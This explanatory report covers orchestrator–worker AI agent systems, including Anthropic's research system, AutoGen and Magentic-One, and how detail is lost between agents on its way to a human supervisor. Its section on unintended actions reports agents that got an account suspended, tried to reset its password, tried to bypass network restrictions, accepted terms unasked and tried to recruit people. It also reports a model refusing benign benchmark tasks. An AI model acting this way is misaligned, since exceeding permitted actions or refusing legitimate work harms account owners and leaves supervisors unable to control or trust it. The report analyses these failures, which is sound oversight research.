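# Orchestrator–worker AI agents and what their reports tell a human supervisor

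## What is an orchestrator–worker system, and where does the person stand in it?

In an orchestrator–worker system, one AI agent divides up a task and other agents carry out the parts. The agent that divides the task, called the lead agent or orchestrator, writes instructions for each worker and combines what they send back into a single answer for the supervisor, the person who set the task. *Orchestrator workers* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presents the design as a way to handle tasks when nobody can predict the best way to divide them, because the lead agent analyses the task before deciding what the parts are. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists searches across many sources and software changes to many files as typical uses.

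Because the workers do the reading, an orchestrator–worker system can read far more than its supervisor could, but the supervisor sees very little of the work. The supervisor learns what the workers read, tried and rejected only as far as the agents write it down for one another. ARCHES, a 2020 report, proposed putting people at several levels of such a hierarchy, and this report examines whether anyone has done so.

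### Agents and context windows

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

The actions are tool calls, because a model cannot open a web page or run a program by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format for each. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software then performs the search or runs the command, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The loop normally ends when the model writes an answer instead of another request. An agent looking for a price might request a search, receive ten links, request one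 of the pages, find no price there, and request the next. Each page it opens makes the conversation longer.

Models process that text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or punctuation marks. In English, 100 tokens come to about 75 words, according to a rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from what the model learned in training. It holds the instructions, the tool descriptions, every tool result, and the model's own reasoning and answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates with about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a long conversation nears the limit, the software can have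 the model summarise everything so far and continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, may drop details, so even an agent working alone does not always keep its whole record (the full log of what it read, did and wrote) in view.

### Why designers split the work

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* names three situations in which several agents consistently do better than one.

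One reason to split work between agents is that a task would fill the context window with material needed only briefly. Models recall information less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic reports this effect, known as context rot, in all models, though some decline more gradually. The guide's example is a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a fault. The order history would add more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's window, nearly all of them irrelevant to the fault. If a second agent reads the history, the first needs only a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Million-token windows have weakened the case for splitting work just to make it fit, and so has compaction, according to the guide, but context rot is still a reason to keep irrelevant material out of the window.

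Parallel work is another reason. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that running workers in parallel, with each making several tool calls at once, cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. That saving is relative to the same workers running in turn. A single agent may finish sooner still because it does less work, and the later guide warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent. It gives thoroughness as the main benefit.

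Specialised tools are the remaining reason. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, so a designer may give each worker only the few tools its part needs. This can also be a safeguard, since a worker with tools only for reading files cannot alter them.

Multi-agent systems use more computation than single agents. According to Anthropic's guide, they use three to ten times as many tokens for an equivalent task. The company's 2025 account says that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, which is in the lower part of the guide's range. All these figures are Anthropic's own, for its own systems. Anthropic advises developers to start with one agent, and has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent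 designs before finding that better instructions for a single agent worked as well.

Much also depends on how the designer divides the task. In one experiment, Anthropic gave planning, programming, testing and reviewing to separate agents, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself because each needed to know the others' reasoning. Research on separate markets is easier to divide, because a worker studying Asia can finish without knowing what another worker found in Europe.

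### Five suppliers and three crossings

A comparison of suppliers also divides cleanly, and an invented case shows what passes between the agents. A purchasing manager at a small bicycle maker asks an orchestrator–worker system to compare five suppliers of aluminium frames on price, delivery time and reliability. Earlier in the conversation the manager has mentioned that the warehouse can hold only 400 frames at a time. The lead agent assigns one supplier to each of five workers. (Anthropic's 2025 rules of thumb suggest two to four workers for a direct comparison, with 10 to 15 tool calls each, so five is a little generous.)

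The workers, the lead agent and the manager each rely on a text in place of the material behind it. The workers get a brief instead of the conversation with the manager, which is in the lead agent's context window. The lead agent gets a report from each worker instead of the pages that worker opened. The manager gets a final report, which the lead agent writes from the five worker reports.

In the invented case, the lead agent's brief asks each worker for the price per frame, the delivery time and any history of late deliveries, but leaves out the 400-frame limit. The worker has no other way to learn of the limit if the system follows the default that Anthropic documents for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on Claude. Under that default, a worker may start with some standing instructions, but it can't see the lead agent's conversation, and the lead agent passes on information only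 through the brief. The exception is a fork, a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.

According to Anthropic's account of its research system, a good brief contains an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the system wrote much less detailed briefs. When workers were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

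The worker on supplier C finds a price of $62 a frame. A footnote on the price list restricts that price to orders of 1,000 frames or more; smaller orders cost $79 a frame. Nothing in the brief indicates that order size matters, so the worker reports $62 and a delivery time of six weeks, and leaves out the restriction. The omission at the first crossing, the brief, has caused another at the second, the worker's report.

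In the Agent SDK, only the worker's final message returns to the lead agent, while the searches and pages behind it stay in the worker's own record. The software scans that message for text that imitates system commands and may add a warning or a backslash, but it never removes or rewords what the worker wrote. So if the footnote is missing from the message, the worker left it out. The lead agent can resume most kinds of worker, with their history intact, and ask them another question, but "$62, six weeks" gives it no reason to do so.

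The same difficulty appears when agents from different makers work together. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, describe a lead agent that delegates a financial risk assessment and receives the summary "Low Risk". Current protocols for communication between agents give the lead agent no built-in way to demand proof of which data the worker analysed.

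**The final report to the person.** The worker assigned to supplier E has noted that the supplier's price comes from a two-year-old list. The lead agent leaves this out when it fits five suppliers into one table. According to Anthropic's documentation, the lead agent receives the worker's full report but may summarise it in its own answer, unless the developer instructs it to reproduce the text word for word.

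The manager reads a table that ranks supplier C first. Supplier A, ranked fourth, charges $68 with no minimum order and would cost $4,400 less than C for 400 frames. Each figure in the table matches one that a worker found. The manager had supplied the fact that would have changed the ranking, and the lead agent had it in its context window when it wrote the table.

### What the ratio shows

The sizes below are equally invented, and serve only to illustrate the proportions.

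| Text | Tokens | English words, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Read by one worker | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Read by all five workers | 500,000 | 375,000 |
| Five worker reports of 1,000 tokens each | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| Final report | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The manager therefore reads text equal to 0.4% of what the workers read (2,000 tokens divided by 500,000). Most of the shortening happens at the second crossing, where each worker cuts 100,000 tokens to 1,000, a factor of 100. The lead agent then cuts 5,000 to 2,000, a factor of 2.5. These figures are invented but roughly in line with Anthropic's description of workers that use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often return 1,000 to 2,000.

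A report can be good even if it is only a small percentage of the length of the material read. It is sufficient for a decision if reading the full record would not change that decision. Web pages consist largely of menus, advertising and text irrelevant to the question, and a manager who wanted only the names of the suppliers that deliver within six weeks would need just one line. A longer report can still be insufficient. At ten times the length, or 4% of the reading, the final report could still omit supplier C's minimum order, whereas adding "for orders of 1,000 frames or more" to the short one would take about ten tokens and leave the ratio at 0.4%. The ratio measures compression, not hand-off loss, which is information that one agent had and the next one needed but that the text between them left out. Finding that loss requires comparing the record with the report for a particular purpose.

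### The supervisor's position

The supervisor is at the top of this arrangement, giving the lead agent instructions before the first crossing and hearing back from it after the third. A single agent doing the same job would have had both the 400-frame limit and the footnote in one context window, barring compaction, and its record would have reached the manager through only the final report. Agents can also work as peers. The experimental agent teams described in Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still have a lead, but the members message one another and the supervisor can write to any of them directly. Xiong and colleagues consider peer collaboration harder to audit, and hierarchy easier to oversee because it keeps responsibility in one place.

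More simply, the supervisor can do the lead agent's job. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets a person start several independent sessions, which Anthropic notes report only to that person. The bicycle maker's manager would then write five briefs and read 5,000 tokens of worker reports instead of a 2,000-token final report. The worker reports would include the date on supplier E's price list, and might include the footnote if the manager remembered to mention the warehouse in the briefs.

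In an orchestrator–worker system, the supervisor has some direct contact with the workers. Anthropic documents two such links in Claude Code. When a worker needs permission for an action, the request appears in the supervisor's main session under that worker's name, and the supervisor can allow or refuse it. The supervisor can also open a worker's transcript. But ordinary workers lack the tool that the lead agent uses to ask the supervisor questions, so the worker on supplier C could ask for permission to run a command but could not ask the manager how many frames the company meant to order. The manager could have found the footnote in the worker's transcript, but only with a reason to look for it among 100,000 tokens.

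## How do AutoGen and Magentic-One divide and track the work?

AutoGen and Magentic-One are open-source systems from Microsoft Research. AutoGen, released in 2023, is a software framework for building groups of agents that send one another messages. Magentic-One, released in November 2024, is a ready-made team built on AutoGen, with a lead agent that plans the task, instructs the workers and keeps written notes on their progress. Because Microsoft published the design in detail, readers can follow a task through the team and see what each agent is given to read.

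### AutoGen, a conversation that a person can join

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) builds systems from participants that receive messages and reply to them. A language model, a person or an ordinary program can write the replies. In the simplest arrangement, an assistant agent writes a program to solve a problem and sends it to a user-proxy agent, which stands in for the person. The user proxy asks the person for input or, if it gets none, runs the program and sends back the result. The assistant corrects its program, and the exchange continues until it meets a stopping condition.

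For larger groups, AutoGen has a group chat manager that chooses the next speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to the other agents, so that they all work from the same conversation. Unlike an orchestrator, the manager keeps no plan and writes no briefs.

A developer can still build an orchestrator from these parts. Wu and colleagues did so when they rebuilt OptiGuide, a system that answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could no longer ship to a particular coffee roastery. A Commander agent passes the question to a Writer agent, which produces code, and a Safeguard agent checks whether the code is safe. If it is, the Commander runs the code, has the Writer explain the result, and gives the explanation to the user. If it isn't, the Commander sends the code back to the Writer, and the workflow has no step for telling the user that this happened.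 In a test on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, separate writing and checking agents identified unsafe code better than a single agent doing both jobs. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5.

How much a person takes part depends on a setting called human_input_mode. The tutorial for AutoGen gives three values:

| Setting | When the agent asks for human input |
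|---|---|
| NEVER | At no point |
| TERMINATE (the default) | When the conversation meets a condition for ending |
| ALWAYS | Every time a message arrives |

Under TERMINATE, the default, the person comes in after the agents have done their work and can reply instead of letting the conversation end, in which case the agents carry on. ALWAYS prompts the person at every message. According to the documentation of AG2, a project that grew out of AutoGen, the person can then skip the turn and let the agent answer automatically, give feedback, or stop the conversation. Each agent has its own setting, so a developer can place people at several points in one conversation. Wu and colleagues describe a mathematics application in which more than one person takes part.

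In October 2025, Microsoft released a preview of AutoGen's successor, Agent Framework, and put AutoGen into maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*. The notice in the repository for Microsoft's *AutoGen* now describes the project as community managed and directs new users to Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of Agent Framework in April, combining AutoGen's orchestration methods with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit. Agent Framework also includes Magentic-One's design, under the name "Magentic orchestration".

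### Magentic-One's four workers

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, divide the work by tool. The lead agent, which they call the Orchestrator, directs four workers:

- WebSurfer operates a web browser.
- FileSurfer opens local files in a read-only viewer and moves between folders.
- Coder writes programs and analyses what the other agents have collected.
- ComputerTerminal runs the programs and installs any software they need.

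ComputerTerminal contains no language model and only executes what it receives, so it is closer to a tool than to an agent. The others ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main version. A second version used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained for longer reasoning, for the Coder and the Orchestrator's planning.

The Orchestrator would send the one WebSurfer to the sites of the bicycle maker's five suppliers in turn. It would not use five workers, because it instructs one agent at a time.

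WebSurfer turns each instruction into a single action, such as a click, a search or a scroll, and returns a screenshot and a written description of the page. Fourney and colleagues compare this to telephone technical support, where the person giving the instructions cannot touch the machine. WebSurfer can also summarise a whole document or answer a question about it, so the Orchestrator doesn't have to ask it to scroll repeatedly. The footnote on supplier C's price list could be lost this way. If the Orchestrator asks for the price per frame, WebSurfer may answer "$62" and return a screenshot that doesn't show the footnote.

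FileSurfer can lose material before any agent summarises it. It converts every document to Markdown, a plain-text format, so Fourney and colleagues say it cannot answer questions about a document's figures or layout. It transcribes audio files, so no agent can answer questions about any music in them.

### The ledgers and the control loop

The Orchestrator keeps its notes in two ledgers. It starts the task ledger when the request arrives, listing facts that the supervisor gave or that it has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. For the bicycle maker, the 400-frame limit would be a given fact, each supplier's price a fact to look up, and the cost of 400 frames a fact to derive. The guesses let the model use information from its training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its workers and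 adds a plan in ordinary language that assigns an agent to each step.

It writes the progress ledger at every turn by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction or question should that agent receive?

If the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. When the count exceeds a limit, which was two in the experiments, the Orchestrator stops to review what went wrong and what it has learned, then revises the facts, the guesses and the plan. Turns taken under one plan form the inner loop, and revisions of the plan form the outer loop.

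```
ledger.facts = given facts, facts to look up, facts to derive, guesses
ledger.plan  = steps, each with an agent's name

repeat:                                     # outer loop
    clear every agent's context
    stalls = 0

    while stalls <= 2:                      # inner loop
        p = answers to the five questions,
            based on ledger and conversation
        if p.satisfied or time or attempts have run out:
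            return answer based on transcript and ledger
        if p.repeating or not p.progressing:
            stalls = stalls + 1
        if stalls <= 2:
            send p.instruction to p.next_agent
            add the reply to the conversation

    work out what went wrong and what the team learned
    update ledger.facts and ledger.plan
```

(The pseudocode restarts the counter with each new plan, which the published description implies without stating.)

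Fourney and colleagues call the plan a hint, and neither the Orchestrator nor the workers have to follow it exactly.

### What the agents see and what the ledgers leave out

The Orchestrator answers its five questions from the task ledger and the current conversation. The workers probably read that conversation too. Fourney and colleagues do not describe the workers' view separately, but the Coder's job includes analysing what other agents have found. Microsoft's source code for a later version also implements the team as a group chat, the arrangement in which AutoGen's manager broadcast every reply to all participants. If the workers do read the conversation, a Coder working out the cost of an order could find the 400-frame limit there even when its own instruction omitted it, which it could not do under Anthropic's default, where a worker sees only its brief. The Coder could find the footnote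 there only if WebSurfer's description or screenshot included it.

Sharing everything also fills each agent's context window with details of other agents' work. *GeoFaham* (2026) describes a system for analysing maps and other geographic data after disasters. The system retains the two ledgers but shows each agent only what its own step requires, to keep prompts short and focused. Its Orchestrator must then judge correctly what each step requires.

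Magentic-One's task ledger contains facts, guesses and a plan. Its published description doesn't mention a place for the source of a fact, a worker's doubts about it, or actions that changed something outside the system. The ledger is ordinary text, so the Orchestrator could add any of these, but the format doesn't require it to. For example, the Orchestrator could record the price from supplier E's two-year-old list as a verified fact with no date.

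The progress ledger is even narrower. It contains three judgements about the current state of the work, the name of an agent and an instruction. Later designs record more history in it. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, uses a Magentic-One-style ledger that also records retries, failed checks and unresolved failures. In that study a fixed program does the orchestrator's job, which is possible because the order of the steps is known in advance. GeoFaham's progress ledger also records failures, but its Orchestrator makes the plan itself.

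Magentic-One deliberately discards the most information when it adopts a new plan, because every agent clears its context. The workers can then use what the team learned under the old plan only if the Orchestrator has written it down. Fourney and colleagues say that the Orchestrator reviews the "full transcript" and the ledger at the end, but they do not specify whether that transcript includes the conversations from before each reset. If it does not, the final report on a task with three plans depends on the ledger for everything that happened under the first two.

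### What reaches the person

The Orchestrator finishes by reporting either a final answer or its best guess. The system also returns a trace of its observations and steps, which a supervisor can check, but the trace can be slow to read. According to Fourney and colleagues, most problems took dozens of rounds and model calls, and a task could take tens of minutes and cost several dollars. They found reading the logs by hand so slow that they had GPT-4o do it.

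Agent Framework, AutoGen's successor, can show more of the work in progress, but only if the developer sets this up. By default, the Python version shows only the final answer of the manager (its name for the Orchestrator), according to Microsoft's documentation. A developer can also display the output of chosen workers, and each new plan and progress ledger as the manager produces it. The developer also limits the number of rounds, stalls and resets. Otherwise, the manager decides everything between the goal and the answer, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

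The supervisor can also review the plan before work starts, and either approve it or send it back with comments. This review is off by default in the framework's Python version and on by default in its .NET version, so whether a supervisor ever sees a plan may depend on which version the developer chose. If the team stalls and the manager makes a new plan, the supervisor gets another request, with the current progress ledger and a note that a stall was the cause. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a related Microsoft system designed around human involvement, also asks for approval of new plans. Even after approval, the agents can take steps that aren't in the plan, because the framework's standard manager uses the prompts from the Magentic-One paper, in which the plan is only a hint.

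The source code of the later AutoGen version does not allow one team to serve as a worker in another Magentic-One team, so the hierarchy has a single layer of workers under a single Orchestrator. Microsoft notes that nobody has tested how well the successor's design performs with workers other than the original four.

### The scores of 2024

Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One between August and October 2024 on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with checkable results. GAIA contains questions that take several tools to answer, such as which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. AssistantBench contains online searches that would take a person several minutes, such as finding the supermarkets near a Chicago park that sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. WebArena contains tasks on working copies of websites, including a forum and a shop.

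| Benchmark | Magentic-One, GPT-4o | Magentic-One, GPT-4o and o1-preview | Best other system | GPT-4 alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (300 test questions) | 32.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench (181 test questions) | 25.3% | 27.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% | not reported |
| WebArena (812 tasks) | 32.8% | not reported | 57.1% | 14.9% | 78.2% |

The AssistantBench row includes credit for partly correct answers. Counting only exact matches, the stronger version of Magentic-One scored 13.3%. Its GAIA score has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points, so the difference between it and the leading system could be due to chance. Two systems did clearly better than Magentic-One on WebArena. The o1-preview version has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on one site and 12% on another, including a request to create a user group called "webagent".

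Fourney and colleagues also checked whether they had tuned Magentic-One to tasks they had already seen. They split WebArena into two parts and used only one while debugging. Magentic-One completed 35.1% of the tasks in that part and 30.5% of the rest. They take the gap as a sign of mild over-fitting, but it is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could also explain it.

The Magentic-One paper suggests that orchestration adds some work to every task and is worthwhile mainly on long ones. The results are mixed. On AssistantBench, Magentic-One trailed the best other system on easy questions and beat it on hard ones. On GAIA, the o1-preview version led at the easiest level (54.8% against 53.8%) and trailed at the hardest (22.9% against 26.5%).

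These scores are useful for comparing designs that ran on similar models in 2024, but not for judging what an orchestrator can do today. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the sample code in Microsoft's current documentation uses gpt-5.4-mini.

### Taking the ledgers away

Fourney and colleagues measured the Orchestrator's contribution by replacing it with AutoGen's simpler group-chat manager and running the GPT-4o team on GAIA's validation questions. Performance fell by 31%. Removing a single worker instead lowered it by 21% to 39%. These percentages must be relative to the full team's score, since the full team answered only about a third of the test questions correctly.

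The paper attributes the 31% to the ledgers, but the simpler manager also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions to the workers. The experiment shows that the ledgers and these other features together helped, but it cannot separate the benefit of keeping notes from that of telling each worker what to do.

In the runs with missing workers, the remaining agents found resourceful workarounds. Without the Coder and ComputerTerminal, they solved one task that should have required running a program by having FileSurfer read the code and predict its output. Without FileSurfer, they looked for an online PDF viewer. A predicted output and a real one look the same in a short final answer, though a supervisor would have good reason to trust them differently.

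### Where the runs went wrong

For the error analysis, GPT-4o summarized the cause of failure in each log, labeled the summary, and merged similar labels over several rounds. The most common label covered agents that repeated an unproductive action, such as a failed search with the same words. The stall counter is meant to catch such repetition, but the label's frequency suggests that it often did so late or not at all. The next most common label covered tasks that the team marked as complete without checking the data. A supervisor would find this failure harder to notice, since an unchecked answer can look the same as a checked one.

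A less common label covers poor communication within the team. In one case of hand-off loss, WebSurfer and FileSurfer did not pass on their findings, and the Orchestrator made decisions on incomplete information. The label also covers vague instructions that workers misread.

These categories are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how often each occurs. They come from labels that a model gave to model-written summaries of the logs, and Fourney and colleagues don't report comparing them with human readings. Some of the examples in their list, such as a "data migration task" and revisions to manuscript drafts, are hard to match to any of the three benchmarks.

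Researchers outside Microsoft saw similar problems. *AgentX* (2025) compares Magentic-One with another way of organising agents. In one application, the agents had to find a research paper, extract the relevant sections and save a summary to a file. In some failed runs the file agent never used its tool for writing, and in others it never got a turn. When the extraction step failed, the Orchestrator made two extra model calls, one to update its facts and one to explain the failure and make a new plan, and then had the paper downloaded again.

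### Unintended actions during testing

During development, a misconfiguration kept the agents from logging in to a WebArena site. They tried repeatedly until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. In other runs, agents noticed that WebArena's Reddit was an imitation and tried to reach the real site, but network restrictions blocked them. Agents also accepted cookie agreements and terms and conditions without asking anyone.

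Fourney and colleagues report that the agents tried to recruit people in a handful of cases. The agents attempted to post on social media and to email textbook authors, and once they drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. None of these attempts succeeded, because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools or because human observers stepped in. The account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how often to expect this behaviour. Microsoft's user documentation for *Magentic-One* warns that agents may try to recruit people and advises users to watch the logs during and after each run.

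On the benchmarks, a final answer would almost certainly not have revealed any of this. The correct answer to the question about presidents' birthplaces is the names of two cities, and the Orchestrator had instructions to answer in exactly the format that the benchmark prescribed, so its answer would not have mentioned an email to a textbook author. The scoring would not have exposed the email either. GAIA and AssistantBench compare only the answer with the expected one. WebArena also checks the state in which the agents leave a page, but only for the result that the task asked for.

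In ordinary use the Orchestrator can write more, and it might mention a suspended account, particularly if the suspension prevented it from finishing. It would have less reason to mention the suspension if the password reset had worked, because the task would be complete and the answer correct. The supervisor would then have a new password without knowing it. This is an inference from the design, as Fourney and colleagues did not compare final answers with logs.

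Someone watching the progress ledgers would have had a better chance of catching the password reset. WebSurfer performs one action per instruction, so the reset would probably have taken several instructions, each visible in that turn's ledger. A click to accept a site's terms might never have appeared there, because WebSurfer could make it while carrying out an instruction about something else. In the successor framework, plan review might also have caught the reset. Repeated login failures should count as a stall, and the supervisor would then see the new plan before the agents acted on it, though the site might already have suspended the account.

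Fourney and colleagues recommend a more direct safeguard, which they repeat in Microsoft's announcement of the system. Agents should recognise actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending emails or submitting forms, and should pause to ask a person before taking them. The supervisor would then learn about the email in time to stop it, even if the Orchestrator later left it out of its answer.

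## How do commercial research systems turn many searches into one report?

Magentic-One sends out one worker at a time, whereas Claude's Research feature, which Anthropic described in June 2025, sends out several at once. They search the web, the user's Google Workspace files and any other connected service, and the system returns a report with citations. According to Anthropic, "the essence of search is compression", so the design relies on the workers to discard most of what they read. How much the supervisor can still check depends on which agent discards the material and whether the supervisor can find it again.

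### From the question to the cited report

The lead agent first works out how complex the question is, which tools suit it and what each worker should do. It saves this plan to a memory outside its context window. The 2025 system cut off any conversation that passed 200,000 tokens, so a plan kept only in the context window could have been lost.

The lead agent then writes the briefs. The output format in a brief strongly influences what the worker returns. If the bicycle maker's lead agent asks for a price and a delivery time, it will probably get those two things. A format with a line for "conditions attached to this price" would have given the worker on supplier C a reason to copy the footnote, even if that worker didn't know about the 400-frame limit.

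Three to five workers normally run at the same time. After each search, a worker assesses how good the results are and what is missing before it writes the next query. Anthropic instructs workers to begin with short, broad queries, because agents tend to write long, specific ones that return little. It also instructs them on how to choose sources. Human testers had noticed a problem that automated tests missed: early versions consistently chose content farms (sites written to rank well in search engines) over academic papers and personal blogs with better information.

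In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for every worker in a group to finish. It could not redirect them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with one another. If the worker researching supplier A had discovered that the industry was about to change its frame sizes, the other four would have finished their searches without knowing. The lead agent could have acted on the discovery only in the next round, when it read the reports and decided whether to start more workers, change its strategy or stop.

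Once the lead agent stops, a separate citation agent receives the findings and looks through the documents for the specific place that supports each claim in the report. The supervisor can then bypass all three crossings by checking a claim against its source. If the final report cites supplier C's price list for the $62, the manager can open the list and may see the footnote. Opening the list is much quicker than searching a worker's transcript.

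However, the citation agent starts from claims already in the report. It can find the source of "$62", but the report has no claim about minimum orders for it to check, and the citation for "$62" would still be correct. Anthropic says this step ensures that all claims are properly attributed, but gives no error rate.

Anthropic's standard for a good report has a similar limit. The company had a language model grade reports on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness (covering every aspect the user asked about), source quality and efficient use of tools. The bicycle maker's report could pass on all five, because it covers price, delivery and reliability, and each figure matches its source.

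When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the company's engineers could not tell from the reports alone whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool. They could diagnose such failures only after they added full tracing of what the agents did. To protect privacy, their routine monitoring tracks patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of conversations.

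### How many workers to start

Early versions of the lead agent started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, or had them search endlessly for sources that did not exist. Models are bad at judging how much effort a question needs, so Anthropic wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while a complex research question may need more than ten workers with clearly divided responsibilities. Direct comparisons, such as the one between suppliers, need an amount of effort between these two.

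These rules also affect how much the lead agent has to compress. If ten workers each return 1,500 tokens, it has to combine 15,000. A single long worker report is easier to reproduce faithfully than ten that partly disagree.

### Saving the work instead of retelling it

Anthropic suggests avoiding some of the retelling by having a worker save its output as a file and send the lead agent only a short reference, such as the file's name and a line about the contents. The lead agent then does not have to copy a long table or program through its context window, which saves tokens and prevents it from altering the text. Anthropic recommends this for code, reports and data visualisations.

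How much this preserves depends on what the worker saves. If the worker on supplier E saves its full report, the manager can open the file and find the note about the two-year-old price list, even if the lead agent drops it from the table. The worker on supplier C left the footnote out of its report, so it would have to save the price list itself to preserve it. References therefore protect a worker's report from the lead agent's editing, but they can't restore what the worker left out. Someone also has to open the file. A lead agent that combines five suppliers from five one-line references has less information than one that reads five reports.

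### What the 90.2% measures

Anthropic's main evidence for the design is an internal research test. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Claude Sonnet 4 workers, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

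The 90.2% gain must be relative, since a gain of 90.2 percentage points would put the single agent below 10%. If the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%, because a higher score would put the team above 100%. Anthropic gives neither score, nor the number of tasks. It says the team's advantage is greatest on questions that split into many independent directions, like the one about board members, so a test with many such questions would favour the team.

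The team's gain over the single agent may come from using more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and the company's account does not mention testing a single agent with as many tokens as the team. Better models cannot explain the gain, because the workers ran on a weaker model than the single agent did.

Anthropic itself attributes most of the difference in performance to token use. It analysed results on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test in which agents look for facts that are hard to find online. The number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. These are correlations, so they do not show that giving a particular agent more tokens would raise its score. Moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling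 Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic sees this finding as support for the architecture, because separate context windows let a system use more tokens than one agent could. That argument was strong when context windows held 200,000 tokens, but million-token windows and compaction have since weakened it.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with teams given the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. Anthropic's account lacks this comparison, though the paper tests a different kind of task, questions that require several facts in succession.

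They also explain why a single agent should do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team passes on, which it produces from C. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it came from. The proof for error rates is simple. Suppose some agent answers well from M. An agent with C could write the same message, ignore everything else and answer in the same way, so its lowest possible error rate can't be higher. The best recommendation anyone could make from "$62, six weeks" is no better than the best one from the whole price list.

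The inequality assumes that the single agent uses C perfectly. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela show that the guarantee then fails. An agent can do better with a good message than with a full record that it reads badly.

Their experiments used four models from 2025 and two sets of questions. The averages across all of them, for the two smallest budgets, were:

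| Design | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Workers in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Two agents that debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither the single agent nor the teams had room for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela report that at every larger budget, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best. The parallel design, in which a planner splits the question and an aggregator combines the answers, is the closest to Anthropic's. It trailed the single agent by almost five points at 500 tokens. The budgets for the two Gemini models are less exact than they appear in the table, because a single agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the limit the researchers set.

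Teams did better when the researchers deliberately corrupted the input text, and structured teams overtook the single agent when the distortion was heavy, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents*. The article also notes that the study did not cover tool use, which limits how far the result applies to Research. Every agent in the experiments could start from the same question and context, but Research's workers have to find the material first, and until they do, no agent has the C that the inequality requires. A single agent could collect the material too, but it would then have to reason with hundreds of thousands of tokens of web pages in its window. Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up when contexts are that long and noisy.

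Comparing a team of agents with agents working independently can make the team look more efficient than it is, as an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests on groups of peer agents with no lead agent. In one test, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and discussed their findings on a shared forum. The figures come from a Chinese account of the study by 冷眸 (2026), *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*. The group found 266 flaws with about 27 million output tokens, while agents working independently found 21 with about 6.5 million. The group therefore found three times as many flaws per token, but about half of its flaws were in parts of the code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12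 flaws were found by both methods, so coordination changed what the agents looked at more than it changed their efficiency.

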